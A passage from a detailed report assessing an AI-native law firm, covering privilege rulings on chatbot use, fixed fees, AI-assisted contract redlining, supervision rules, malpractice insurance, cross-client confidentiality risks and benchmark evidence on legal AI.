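A firm can meet these duties by signing a business contract that bars the model's supplier from training on client documents and requires it to delete them promptly. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, has published a sample disclosure notice for clients. In it, a firm promises to review every AI tool for privacy and security before using it, to avoid free consumer versions and to take responsibility for the output. A Blackletter client could ask for the same promises in writing.

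### Whether AI use puts privilege at risk

Privilege matters most in a lawsuit, when each side can demand the other's documents. If the retailer later sued the startup, it would want to read the lawyer's private advice to the startup about the contract's weak points. That advice is normally privileged, but the contract and the drafts the two sides exchanged are not.

The federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, considered a client who had used a chatbot on his own. Prosecutors had accused Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors out of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it arrested him. Rakoff gave three reasons why privilege didn't cover them:

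- Claude isn't a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and his lawyer.
- Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because the privacy policy he had accepted let Anthropic train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
- He wasn't seeking legal advice from his lawyers when he used Claude, since they hadn't told him to use it, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

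Rakoff called the third reason a closer question. He wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, the tool might arguably have functioned like "a highly trained professional" working as the lawyer's agent. American courts have long extended privilege to such helpers, such as an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books.

That remark is encouraging for Blackletter, whose lawyers choose the AI system and use it to advise clients. As Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) points out, the ruling doesn't mean that using AI automatically waives privilege, because Rakoff applied ordinary principles that don't depend on the technology. But "might arguably" is weak support. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* advises that a lawyer's direction must be genuine, documented and cover "every step". The "every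 step" requirement goes further than Rakoff did, and it would be awkward for any firm whose agents carry out many steps between a lawyer's instructions. The safest course is to record which lawyer opened the matter, what she asked the system to do and when she reviewed the result.

The more immediate danger comes from clients. Rakoff also held that Heppner waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by entering it into Claude. A founder who pastes Blackletter's summary into a consumer chatbot to ask what "indemnity" means could likewise lose protection for the summary. Startup founders are likely to do this, so the firm should warn them and offer its own system for such questions.

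A Michigan court took a different view of a related protection, the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the plaintiff represented herself and used AI tools to prepare her case. The court held that she hadn't waived protection, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons" and entering material into them doesn't disclose it to an opponent, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. The magistrate judge issued the decision on 10 February 2026, the same day Rakoff announced his from the bench.

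The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. *Warner* didn't address attorney-client privilege, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes. Disclosure to almost any outsider can end that privilege, whereas work product usually loses protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to. McGuireWoods finds it surprising that Rakoff also refused work product protection. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends his ruling on privilege. *Warner* is little help for the scheduling contract, because work on a routine sale isn't done in preparation for litigation.

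More decisions are coming. *AI, privilege, and discovery in view of 'Heppner' and 'Morgan'* (Desai and Haars, 2026) discusses *Heppner* alongside *Morgan v. V2X*, a 2026 decision from a federal court in Colorado. None of these decisions binds Ontario courts, so the Toronto office can't assume that its clients' communications will be treated the same way.

### The quote

Software can identify the type of contract, compare it with earlier ones and propose a price in seconds. That works well for a short confidentiality agreement. A sales contract is harder to price because much of the work depends on how stubborn the retailer's lawyers are, which the software can't tell from the document. A lawyer should therefore set limits on the software's quotes and handle unusual contracts herself. She also has to check which law governs the contract and whether anyone at the firm can competently and lawfully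 advise on it.

Blackletter doesn't state in its listing whether the price covers one review or the whole negotiation. If it covers one review, the startup may pay again each time the retailer sends back changes. Crosby, a New York firm that specialises in commercial contracts, charges once per deal, though it lost a lot of money before it got that pricing right. In *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered*, an interview on Stanford Law School's podcast, Crosby's chief executive, Ryan Daniels, argues that a firm earns more by being stubborn if it charges for every round of changes, while a single price gives it a reason to get the contract signed.

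Daniels thinks clients find this sincere because Crosby loses money if it negotiates badly. It does lose money when bad negotiating drags a deal out, but a lawyer can also finish quickly by giving in, which leaves the client with worse terms. A single price per deal works best when the client has already decided which points the lawyer may concede.

Professional rules allow fixed fees but limit their size. The ABA's model rule requires a reasonable fee, New York prohibits an excessive one, and Ontario's rule 3.6-1 requires fees that are fair, reasonable and disclosed in good time. New York lawyers must explain the scope of the work and the fee in writing if they expect to charge $3,000 or more, with an exception for repeat work of the same general kind.

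Opinion 512's guidance on fees is directly relevant to firms like Blackletter. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they actually spend, and they should treat the cost of some AI tools as overhead, according to a summary by Briefpoint, a legal software company. Under the opinion, it may also be unreasonable for a lawyer to charge the same flat fee if AI lets her finish a task much faster. For example, a client could object if a firm kept charging a flat $4,000 for a review after software had cut the work from ten hours to four.

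LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* praises much of the opinion but says it "misfires" on fees. There is a good case against tying a fixed fee closely to time. The client agreed to the price for a result, and the firm would have absorbed the loss if the job had overrun. The firm may also have spent heavily on the software that saved the time. Mitchell Williams' *ABA Addresses Lawyer Generative AI Use* summarises the standard as a fee consistent with both "the time spent and the value provided", which leaves room for those arguments.

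ABA opinions are advisory, and a business client that accepted a clear price would probably struggle to show that it was excessive. Blackletter's position is stronger if it charges half as much as its competitors. The risk of a successful challenge would grow if reviews took a lawyer only a few minutes and prices stayed the same. Clients are more likely to complain about a second invoice than about an excessive price, and those complaints would be the first sign that the quote had been unclear.

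### Drafting: one clause from playbook to redline

The retailer's draft contract caps the startup's liability at five times the annual fee, or $300,000. Another clause makes the startup pay the retailer's losses from a data breach, with no limit. The startup would prefer to cap both at one year's fees and will accept two years' fees. Under its playbook, the lawyer must ask the chief executive before agreeing to anything higher.

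BlackletterOS, or any similar system, could compare the draft with the playbook and produce a redline, a marked-up version showing the proposed changes. The redline would replace both amounts with $60,000 and add a short explanation for the retailer.

| | Ordinary claims | Data breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's draft | $300,000 | No limit |
| Startup's preferred position | $60,000 | $60,000 |
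| Startup's fallback | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| AI redline | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Lawyer's proposal | $120,000 | $1 million |

The redline follows the playbook, but the retailer will almost certainly reject it. The software will hold records on 40,000 employees. If a breach cost $10 a person (an assumed figure), the retailer would lose $400,000 and recover $60,000. The lawyer also knows that the startup wants to sign this month and has insurance that pays up to $1 million for data breaches. So she offers the fallback on ordinary claims and a separate $1 million cap for breaches. This ends the unlimited liability and gives the retailer a reason to agree.

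Her proposal exceeds the startup's fallback, so she needs the chief executive's approval. She should also read the insurance policy, because many policies exclude some liabilities that a company takes on by contract. If this one does, the startup might have to pay the $1 million itself.

A capable AI system could suggest the same compromise if it had the insurance details and the deadline. This is the best argument for giving BlackletterOS a memory of each client. The lawyer would still have to confirm that the details were current, find out how much risk the chief executive would accept and take responsibility for the advice.

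Failures at this stage can be hard to see. A system that checks one clause at a time might fix the liability cap in one clause and miss unlimited liability in another. The redline could also include an internal comment saying that the startup will settle for two years' fees. Once the retailer's lawyer reads that comment, the startup can no longer expect to get its preferred position. Someone should read the document as the other side will see it before it goes out.

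The lawyer handling the draft must be competent, which under Opinion 512 includes reasonably understanding what the AI tool can and can't do. The firm must also supervise the work. Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, which New York has adopted in its own version, make managers responsible for reasonable oversight of lawyers and the non-lawyers who help them, and Opinion 512 extends that oversight to AI tools. In Ontario, rule 6.1-1 gives the lawyer complete professional responsibility for her practice and requires her to directly supervise any non-lawyer to whom she delegates tasks.

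Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the work, so a firm with good evidence of its software's accuracy could justify a lighter check on a routine confidentiality agreement. Blackletter promises that an experienced lawyer "leads the work", but that could mean reading all 30 pages of a contract or only the clauses that the software flagged, so the startup should ask which.

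### How Crosby divides the work

Crosby has described its process in much more detail than Blackletter has, though mostly through its chief executive. Daniels told Stanford that Crosby had handled almost 30,000 deals and typically returned work in two to four hours. When a contract comes in, an agent chooses a lawyer who has the right expertise, has seen the contract before or knows the client. Other agents review the document and mark it up.

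A lawyer then reviews the markup. QOSHE's *Why This AI Law Firm Is Ditching The Billable Hour* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, describes how Crosby lawyer Ross Weiser handles legal nuances that the agents missed and checks that they haven't invented anything. He also suggests changes to the agents' instructions and explains to AI researchers why one answer is legally better than another. Blackletter presumably expects similar work from its recruits.

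Crosby measures its progress by human review time, the number of minutes a lawyer spends on a comparable task. The whole company looks at the figure every week. Three times a week, engineers, researchers and lawyers discuss reviews that took more than about two hours and work out what went wrong. Engineers also mark up contracts themselves once a week to understand the job.

Review time is useful for tracking efficiency but doesn't reliably show quality. If it falls from 40 minutes to 15, the software may have improved, or lawyers may have stopped reading as carefully. Discussing only the slow reviews can also leave errors unnoticed, because a lawyer who misses one finishes quickly. Crosby could catch some of these errors by having a second lawyer recheck a random sample of fast reviews. Blackletter needs the same check for work done under its 24-hour promise.

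Daniels concedes that the pressure on review time went too far at first. Lawyers felt they were working for the agents, because contracts kept arriving unless they marked themselves as unavailable. Crosby changed the default so that lawyers now ask for the next contract when they are ready, and they can tell the routing agent that a colleague would suit a task better. Daniels presents this mainly as a way to improve morale, but it probably also helps with supervision, because a lawyer who controls her own queue can slow down for a difficult contract.

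He also says that Crosby has never seen a deal close without some human judgement, and that in many deals a lawyer departed from the playbook. Crosby puts lawyers in its process by design, so this doesn't show how many contracts would have turned out well without them. But the departures from the playbook suggest that a firm can't write down its lawyers' preferences once and leave the rest to software. Daniels worries that senior lawyers disagree about what good work looks like, which makes it hard to train AI on their corrections or to measure its accuracy.

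### Delivery, liability and insurance

Within 24 hours, the startup should have a redline to send to the retailer and a summary of the changes. Software can draft both. Besides getting the contract right, the lawyer must make sure the client understands the risks well enough to make a decision. Busy founders will often read only the summary. If it gives the liability cap as $120,000 and leaves out the $1 million for data breaches, the founder may misunderstand the contract she signs, even if it is drafted correctly. The lawyer should therefore check the summary at least as carefully as the redline.

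An error may stay hidden until the retailer makes a claim, perhaps years later. The startup could then sue for malpractice. It would have to show that the lawyer fell below the standard of a reasonably careful lawyer and that this caused its loss. Blaming the software would be a weak defence, because the lawyer chose to rely on it.

Liability is one of the clearest differences between hiring Blackletter and buying a contract-review tool. A software company can usually cap its liability at a year's fees, as the startup tries to do with the retailer, but a law firm mostly can't. New York's Rule 1.8(h) bars lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability to clients in advance, and Ontario's Solicitors Act voids a term in a fee agreement that frees a lawyer from liability for negligence. If a separate company supplies the firm's software, that company's terms may still cap its liability, so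 the client's claim should be against the law firm.

That right is worth only as much as the firm can pay, and a young firm has few assets beyond its insurance. Lawyers in private practice in Ontario must carry primary insurance from LAWPRO, a company the Law Society owns. The standard policy pays up to $1 million CAD per claim and $2 million in total per year. New York doesn't require malpractice insurance. Blackletter hasn't published details of any additional cover.

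Automation creates an unusual problem for malpractice insurance because an error in a shared playbook can end up in dozens of contracts, whereas a tired lawyer's mistake usually affects only one. If one bad clause goes into 50 contracts and costs each client $100,000, the total loss is $5 million. Malpractice policies often treat claims from the same error as a single claim, so a policy with a $1 million limit might pay each client only a fifth of its loss.

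These policies normally cover claims that clients make while the policy is in force, whenever the mistake occurred. If a startup law firm closes and doesn't buy extended cover, a client who finds an error two years later may have nobody to collect from. Some insurers have also begun to add AI exclusions to business liability policies. Before sending an important contract, a client can ask for proof of insurance, the limit for related claims and confirmation that the policy covers work done with AI.

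### When one client's matter shapes another's advice

After the retailer signs, the lawyer's compromise becomes useful knowledge. BlackletterOS could store it in three ways, and Blackletter hasn't disclosed which it uses:

- **In the client's own record.** The next time the startup sells to a large company, the system can suggest the same two caps.
- **In a playbook for many clients.** A lawyer could add a general rule to propose a separate cap for data breaches when the buyer demands unlimited liability.
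- **In the AI model itself.** The firm could train a model on its past redlines, so that they influence every later draft.

The first is the safest, but records go out of date. If the startup lets its insurance lapse, the system may keep recommending a $1 million cap that the company can no longer afford. A lawyer should confirm facts like these at the start of each matter.

The other two can affect different clients. Suppose a month later a payroll startup asks Blackletter to review a contract with the same retailer. The system suggests a $1 million cap for data breaches because the retailer accepted that cap in the last deal. But the startup has no insurance for breaches, and a single one could bankrupt it. The advice might look well supported because it comes from a real deal with the same buyer, so a hurried lawyer could be less likely to question it.

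The suggestion also raises a confidentiality problem, even if it suits the second client. New York's Rule 1.6 bars lawyers from using a client's confidential information to benefit a third person without the client's informed consent, and Ontario's rule 3.3-2 is similar. Neither rule requires proof that the first client was harmed. Telling the payroll company what the retailer accepted from the scheduling company would very likely break both rules.

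Lawyers use what they learn from one client to serve the next. New York's rule allows this, since confidential information doesn't ordinarily include a lawyer's legal knowledge or what is generally known in a trade. That covers knowing that large buyers often accept a separate cap for data breaches, but not that a particular retailer accepted $1 million in October. A lawyer tends to remember the lesson and forget the figure, but software can keep the figure and show it to every lawyer in the firm, including those who never worked for the retailer and wouldn't realise where it came from.

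Opinion 512 warns that lawyers who use a self-learning tool inside one firm could unknowingly reveal one client's information while helping another. Its consent requirement therefore applies even if no document leaves the firm. Blackletter's clients know that it uses AI because it advertises this, but knowing that isn't consent to reuse their negotiating positions.

Removing names offers limited protection because Blackletter is a small firm with many clients in the same industry. A lawyer who sees "a scheduling startup" and "a national retailer" may guess both. A better safeguard is to keep each client's records separate and have a lawyer remove prices, parties and unusual terms before approving anything for a shared playbook. The system should also show lawyers the source of each suggestion so they can tell a general rule from another client's secret.

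Other firms are building the same kind of memory. Talairis, a Seattle firm for startups, keeps what its founders call a "client genome" of each company's contracts, risk preferences and history, according to Trend Hunter's *Talairis Law Group Launches Its AI Assistant Platform*. Its partners review all output before delivery, which can catch bad advice, but they will recognise another client's confidential terms only if they know where those terms came from.

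## How well AI does contract and company work

Blackletter hasn't published any measurement of its own legal work, and no outside test has appeared, so the available evidence comes from other people and other products. The firm's model assumes that lawyers with software built for them work better and faster than lawyers at a traditional firm. The most direct test would give the same contracts to both kinds of firm and compare the results, but nobody seems to have published one.

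The evidence includes three kinds of comparison that people often confuse. Some studies compare AI working alone with lawyers. Others compare lawyers who have AI with lawyers who don't, which is closer to what Blackletter sells. A few compare legal software with general models such as ChatGPT, which is relevant to whether BlackletterOS adds anything. A good result in one comparison doesn't imply a good result in the others. For instance, a model might draft better than most lawyers and still not help a lawyer who can't tell when it is wrong.

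### AI against lawyers

AI does best at answering legal questions. In a Stanford University (2026) study, law professors wrote and answered 40 contract law questions that a student might ask, then graded one another's answers and AI answers without knowing which was which. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor. Vals AI (2025), a company that tests AI models, set 200 questions on American legal research, and both legal and general AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers. But startups usually hire Blackletter to change a document rather than to answer a question.

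Legal Benchmarks, a research project, tested drafting by lawyers and AI tools in 2025. Lawyers produced reliable drafts in 56.7% of tasks on average, and the best lawyer did so in 70%, according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73.3%. Its lead over the best lawyer would be one task in a test of 30. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the software took seconds.

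The lawyers and the AI tools made different mistakes. One lawyer typed 9% instead of 10% in a penalty clause, while every AI tool got the figure right. In another task, only the lawyer copied the parties' full details from a screenshot. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may well read the screenshot correctly.

Ivo, which sells contract-review software, compared its product with an experienced lawyer from one of the 25 largest American firms. Each reviewed 19 contracts, and three technology lawyers graded the markups blind. The lawyer scored 4.56 out of 10 and Ivo's software 4.52. The lawyer took about 32 minutes per contract, while the software averaged under three. Ivo ran the test itself, and one lawyer doesn't represent the profession. Both scores were also oddly low. Either the judges were very strict or they found many problems even in work from a leading firm,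 so the similar scores don't show that either set of markups was fit to send.

### Whole matters

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026 to test agents on longer jobs. In each task, the agent gets an instruction and a file of client documents and has to produce finished work. In one public example, it has to write a report on which of an acquisition target's contracts restrict a sale of the company or a transfer of the contract. Each task has a list of criteria, such as facts the report must include, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

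In May, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks, according to Harvey's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). By 19 November, the best score was 27%, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which covers 44 models on 120 unpublished tasks. In between, Harvey and Vals AI corrected some tasks and improved the software around the models, which may explain part of the rise.

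| Model | Tasks passed in full | Criteria met | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 27.1% | 96.3% | $10.55 | 29 minutes |
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 25.0% | 95.6% | $0.12 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 16.3% | 94.6% | $7.33 | 50 minutes |

Most of the gap between each model's two percentages is due to arithmetic. If a task has 35 criteria and a model has a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 35 only 27% of the time. People can therefore use the same run to argue for or against the claim that AI is nearly ready for legal work, depending on which percentage they quote.

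For a firm whose lawyers review every draft, the 96% is more encouraging, because it suggests that the lawyer has one or two things to fix instead of a document to rewrite. But she doesn't know which, and the scoring doesn't separate a trivial omission from a missed right to terminate. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes an agent system tested on the benchmark, also points out that no human lawyers have taken it under controlled conditions. The 27% pass rate therefore doesn't show that lawyers do better. Judging by the drafting study, many of them would fail a test that allows no misses.

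A model's general reputation is a poor guide to its performance on these tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, passed only 5% of tasks in the November run. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, led a separate July run with 14.2%. The two runs used different software and AI graders, so the scores aren't comparable, but the contrast suggests results depend heavily on the set-up. With only 120 tasks, chance alone can also move a score by about four points, enough to account for the whole gap between first and fifth place in November.

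AI has been tested less on due diligence, the document review before a company sale. In *From Data Room to Report*, Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built with the German law firm GÖRG. It sorts a seller's documents into 72 types, extracts key facts and drafts a report from findings that lawyers have checked. On 149 documents from two real deals, GPT-5.4 ranked the correct type first 98% of the time in one deal and 95% in the other. An expert checked 41 extracted answers and found all of them correct.

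That sample is too small to show high accuracy, as Hübers and colleagues acknowledge. A system that gets 7% of answers wrong would produce 41 correct ones in a row about one time in 20. Hübers and colleagues also haven't formally tested the report stage. The results support using AI to organise the documents for a merger, but they are much weaker evidence for using it to advise a buyer on what the documents mean.

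Negotiation is harder to score because the right edit depends on what each side wants. Crosby built a test called RedlineBench with the AI data company micro1. It covers several rounds of negotiation over a software contract, so a model has to decide what to concede as well as what to change. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall in the initial results.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites other micro1 tests that found substantial weaknesses in contract review that depends on context. Zhang, Esposito and Yang all work for micro1, though they note that independent benchmarks support the same conclusion about complex legal work. These weaknesses matter for Blackletter because the retailer's liability cap, for example, depends on bargaining power and insurance as much as on wording.

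### Lawyers with AI against lawyers without it

Randomised trials give the best evidence on this comparison, since chance decides who gets the AI and enthusiasts can't skew the result. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that law students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

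Later tools did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal product that draws on legal sources. In the trial, 127 students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, according to Michigan Law (2025). They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The tasks included drafting a contract, writing a legal memo and emailing a client.

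Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by a statistically significant 50% to 130%. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study, and the software companies supplied only free access. The students did the work in October and November 2024, so both tools are now old. In a newer trial with about 100 students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and recent tools produced better work than earlier ones, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

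A trial at Stanford tested work more like checking a contract. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt collection cases in which the debtor hadn't responded. Before a court rules for the creditor, someone must confirm that the file meets a list of legal requirements. The files averaged 55 pages. In half of the reviews, students used an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that judged whether the file met each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on.

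Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The assistant helped most when they had to search many pages for a fact. For the requirement to prove the amount of the debt, they made 62% fewer errors. It made almost no difference to accuracy when they had to compare two specific documents. Most of the benefit came from the software itself, which was nearly as accurate alone as with a student.

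These trials support Blackletter's assumption about speed and, with newer tools, about quality. They are weaker evidence about the experienced lawyers it is recruiting. In the GPT-4 trial, the least skilled students gained the most, so a lawyer with eight years of practice may gain more in speed than in quality.

The trials also had a control group without AI, but many traditional firms now use it. About 40% of professional organisations used generative AI in 2026, according to a survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026). A client comparing Blackletter with an established firm may therefore find that lawyers at both have AI. Blackletter's advantage would then have to come from better software or from lawyers who use it more fully.

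### Legal products against general models

Blackletter could give its lawyers a subscription to a general model and spend nothing on engineers. Whether BlackletterOS is worth building depends on how much more it helps them than a general model would.

Companies that sell legal software report large improvements over general AI models in tests they designed themselves. In Ivo's test, Ivo scored 4.52 and Claude for Word, a version of Anthropic's general assistant that works inside Microsoft Word, scored 3.50. In GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench*, GC AI's product beat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in every category. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) ranks LegalOn's product first, ahead of ten general models.

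LegalOn's test helps explain where such an advantage comes from. It checked contracts against 21 precise requirements, and an AI judge compared the reviews by LegalOn's product with those by general models. The general models received the whole contract and all the requirements at once, while LegalOn's product, which runs on the same kind of models, checked each requirement separately. The test therefore shows the value of splitting up the job at least as much as the value of legal training. A competent engineer can set up a general model to work the same way, and a patient lawyer can give it the requirements one at a time.

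There is little independent evidence. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT was one of four products in Vals AI's legal research study, but that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest sellers of legal research, didn't take part. Harvey's analysis of its May results gives some support to building a process around a model. Agents that checked and then revised their drafts passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average. That is a large difference when the best model passes only 7.1% of tasks, but the agents chose whether to check their work, so better agents may check more often.

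BlackletterOS could plausibly beat a general model used on its own by checking each point separately, showing lawyers the source of each answer and remembering the client's earlier deals. The first two are easy to copy, and general models increasingly do them without being asked, so the record of earlier deals is the advantage most likely to last.

### Invented citations and the errors in contracts

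The best-known failure of legal AI is inventing court cases. Lawyers have cited such cases in briefs, and judges have fined some of those lawyers. Williams writes that one database lists 2,293 incidents. A client could easily take this as the main risk of hiring an AI-based firm.

Evidence about invented case citations has little bearing on contract work, because a supply contract or an offer letter rarely cites any cases. An invented citation is also unusually easy to catch, since anyone can look it up. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the text, from errors of omission, where something is missing. A reader can check the text against a source, but can find an omission only by working out what the document should contain.

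The scheduling startup's contract with the retailer could go wrong in several ways that no case database would reveal:

- **A missing clause.** The draft lets the retailer cancel at any time but doesn't require it to pay for the months it has used. Every sentence in the document is correct, so the software flags nothing.
- **An inconsistent definition.** The contract caps liability at "the Fees". One section defines these as the annual $60,000, while the order form uses the same word for the three-year total of $180,000. The startup thinks it has agreed to a third of what the retailer will claim.
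- **A term that doesn't suit the deal.** A clause from an older template promises repairs at the customer's premises, though the startup sells software over the internet and has nobody to send.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) is a benchmark that tests models on contracts with deliberately inserted flaws, such as undefined terms used interchangeably and deleted wording that leaves two sections in conflict. *ContractScrub* tests models on the final read-through for errors and inconsistencies. According to its abstract, nobody had formally evaluated language models on this task before, although it is routine and an obvious candidate for automation.

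LegalOn found that general models often recognised the topic of a clause but missed the details. For example, they accepted a confidentiality agreement that never stated its purpose, and a review period without checking that it lasted the required 30 days. When a rule had two conditions, they sometimes approved a contract that met only one. LegalOn has an interest in stressing these failures, and newer models than the ones it tested may make fewer of them. These details are still the right things to test, and people can easily miss them in a quick review too.

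### How many errors reach the client

The quality of the work clients receive depends on the reviewing lawyer as much as on the software. In a hypothetical example, Blackletter handles 1,000 matters and 10% of the AI drafts contain a serious error. If the lawyer catches 80% of those, she corrects 80 drafts and 20 flawed ones reach clients.

| Drafts with a serious error | Share the lawyer catches | Flawed matters per 1,000 |
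|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 10% | 45% | 55 |
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 20 |

If a lawyer catches 80% of 100 flawed drafts, clients receive 20 flawed documents. If better software halves the number of flawed drafts to 50 but the lawyer's catch rate falls to 60%, the firm's engineers can truthfully report that their drafts have improved, but clients still receive 20 flawed documents.

A traditional firm has the same two rates, since a junior lawyer drafts, a partner reviews, and some errors get past both. Neither kind of firm publishes its numbers, but studies have found many errors in human legal work. In the Legal Benchmarks study, lawyers failed to produce a reliable draft in over 40% of tasks. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had already approved and found that 4% had defects that should have stopped the judgment, 10% should have led to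 a smaller award, and 32% needed correction first. Of the 92 of these cases that they had sampled from incoming requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court rejected none.

Court staff there spend about four minutes on a case, so the audit mainly shows how time pressure affects review. Students with up to ten minutes and no AI rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects. With the assistant, they rejected 82%. These rates are rough because there were only 11 such cases, but they make an 80% catch rate look plausible for a careful reader with enough time. However, they measure how well people find defects in someone else's filing. The assistant's own mistakes are harder to find because its advice misleads the reader.

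Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's answer automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell even among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%, and fell further among inexperienced ones, from 79.7% to 19.8%, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

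A lawyer can check an AI's answer by rereading the clause in a way that a radiologist can't with a shadow on a mammogram. The students in the Stanford trial caught most of the assistant's mistakes, perhaps because it showed them the passages behind each answer. But they accepted some wrong answers on points that students without AI got right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra effort or if they already thought well of AI. Both conditions are likely at a firm that promises work in 24 hours and hires people who believe in its software.

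None of these studies followed lawyers for months while they reviewed drafts that were nearly always right. Their attention would probably fade, since a lawyer who finds nothing wrong in 40 contracts has little reason to read the next one as closely. Williams argues that there is no body of evidence on how often AI fails at legal work, how serious its failures are or how easily they can be detected, even though the rules rely on lawyers to catch its mistakes. Quoted passages help a reviewer confirm what the software found, but to catch missing clauses, she probably needs to list what the contract should contain before she sees the AI's markup.

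### What a client could ask Blackletter to measure

The most useful measure is the share of finished matters that contain a serious error. Blackletter could estimate it by having a second lawyer recheck a large enough random sample. If 2% of matters contain a serious error, a recheck of 100 has a 13% chance of finding none, and the firm would need to recheck about 150 to be 95% sure of finding at least one. A client would also need to know which errors the firm counts as serious. Thomson Reuters has lawyers grade its AI's work on correctness, completeness, readability and overall judgement (Thomson Reuters, 2026), and completeness is especially important in a contract.

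To measure the catch rate, the firm could plant known errors in drafts and count how many its lawyers find before the drafts go out. Half of the planted errors should be deletions, because a lawyer who spots every wrong figure may still not notice a missing clause. If a lawyer catches 40 out of 50, the 80% in the example is about right. The firm would have to repeat the test every few months to learn whether its lawyers were becoming less careful, and it would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors they missed.

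Blackletter could test BlackletterOS by having the same lawyers work on similar contracts, using BlackletterOS for some and a good general model with the same playbook for others. Independent lawyers would grade the results blind. A client can run a smaller test by sending Blackletter a contract that the client's previous law firm has already reviewed, then asking a third lawyer which markup she would rather sign. The client might see a pattern after five or six contracts, though one would prove little.

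These figures should be separate for each type of work, since a low error rate on confidentiality agreements is no evidence about mergers. They also go out of date when a firm switches to a newer model, because the switch changes its drafts and perhaps the kinds of mistakes in them. A client should therefore ask when the firm last ran the test and which model it was using then.

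## Setting a fixed price and staffing the work so that it pays

Blackletter tells startups that its fees are "often under half the cost of legacy firms". Investors' money could cover any losses from low fees for a while, but to make a profit, Blackletter needs its lawyers to finish each matter in few enough hours and its clients to send enough matters to keep them busy. Blackletter doesn't publish its prices, so the best guide to what it might charge is what similar firms charge.

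### What similar firms charge

General Legal, an American firm founded in January 2026, reviews and negotiates commercial contracts for growing companies. *General Legal Reviews*, a page on the software review site G2, gives its prices. Moritz's prices come from LawFuel's profile of the firm, which calls them indicative. They are consistent with a client's comment in Moritz's launch announcement that it paid $750 for a master services agreement, the main contract between a supplier and a customer.

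| Work | General Legal | Moritz |
|---|---|---|
| Short contract | $250 (up to 3 pages) | Not listed |
| Ordinary contract | $500 (4 to 50 pages) | About $700 (up to 30 pages) |
| Long contract | $10 a page (over 50 pages) | About $1,500 (up to 200 pages) |
| New documents | $2,000 for a custom contract | About $2,000 for a master services agreement, terms of service and privacy policy |
| Startup financing | Not listed | From about $2,500 |

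General Legal says the firms that startups usually hire charge $500 to $2,000 an hour. Its co-founder JP Mohler says in Artificial Lawyer's *How Do AI-Native Law Firms Work?* (2026) that a mid-sized or large firm spends eight to ten hours on an average master services agreement. At those rates, the agreement would cost $4,000 to $20,000. Blackletter could therefore charge almost $2,000, nearly four times General Legal's price, and still cost less than half as much as the cheapest of these firms. But the hourly rates and the hours both come from General Legal, a competitor that benefits from making older firms look slow and expensive.

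Not every startup uses an expensive firm. In *Flat-fee legal work, reviewed by the attorney you hire*, Tokmakov (2026) offers to draft or redline a contract for a flat $1,000. He is licensed in California and Washington state. A founder who already hires a lawyer at that price would not save money by paying Blackletter $1,600.

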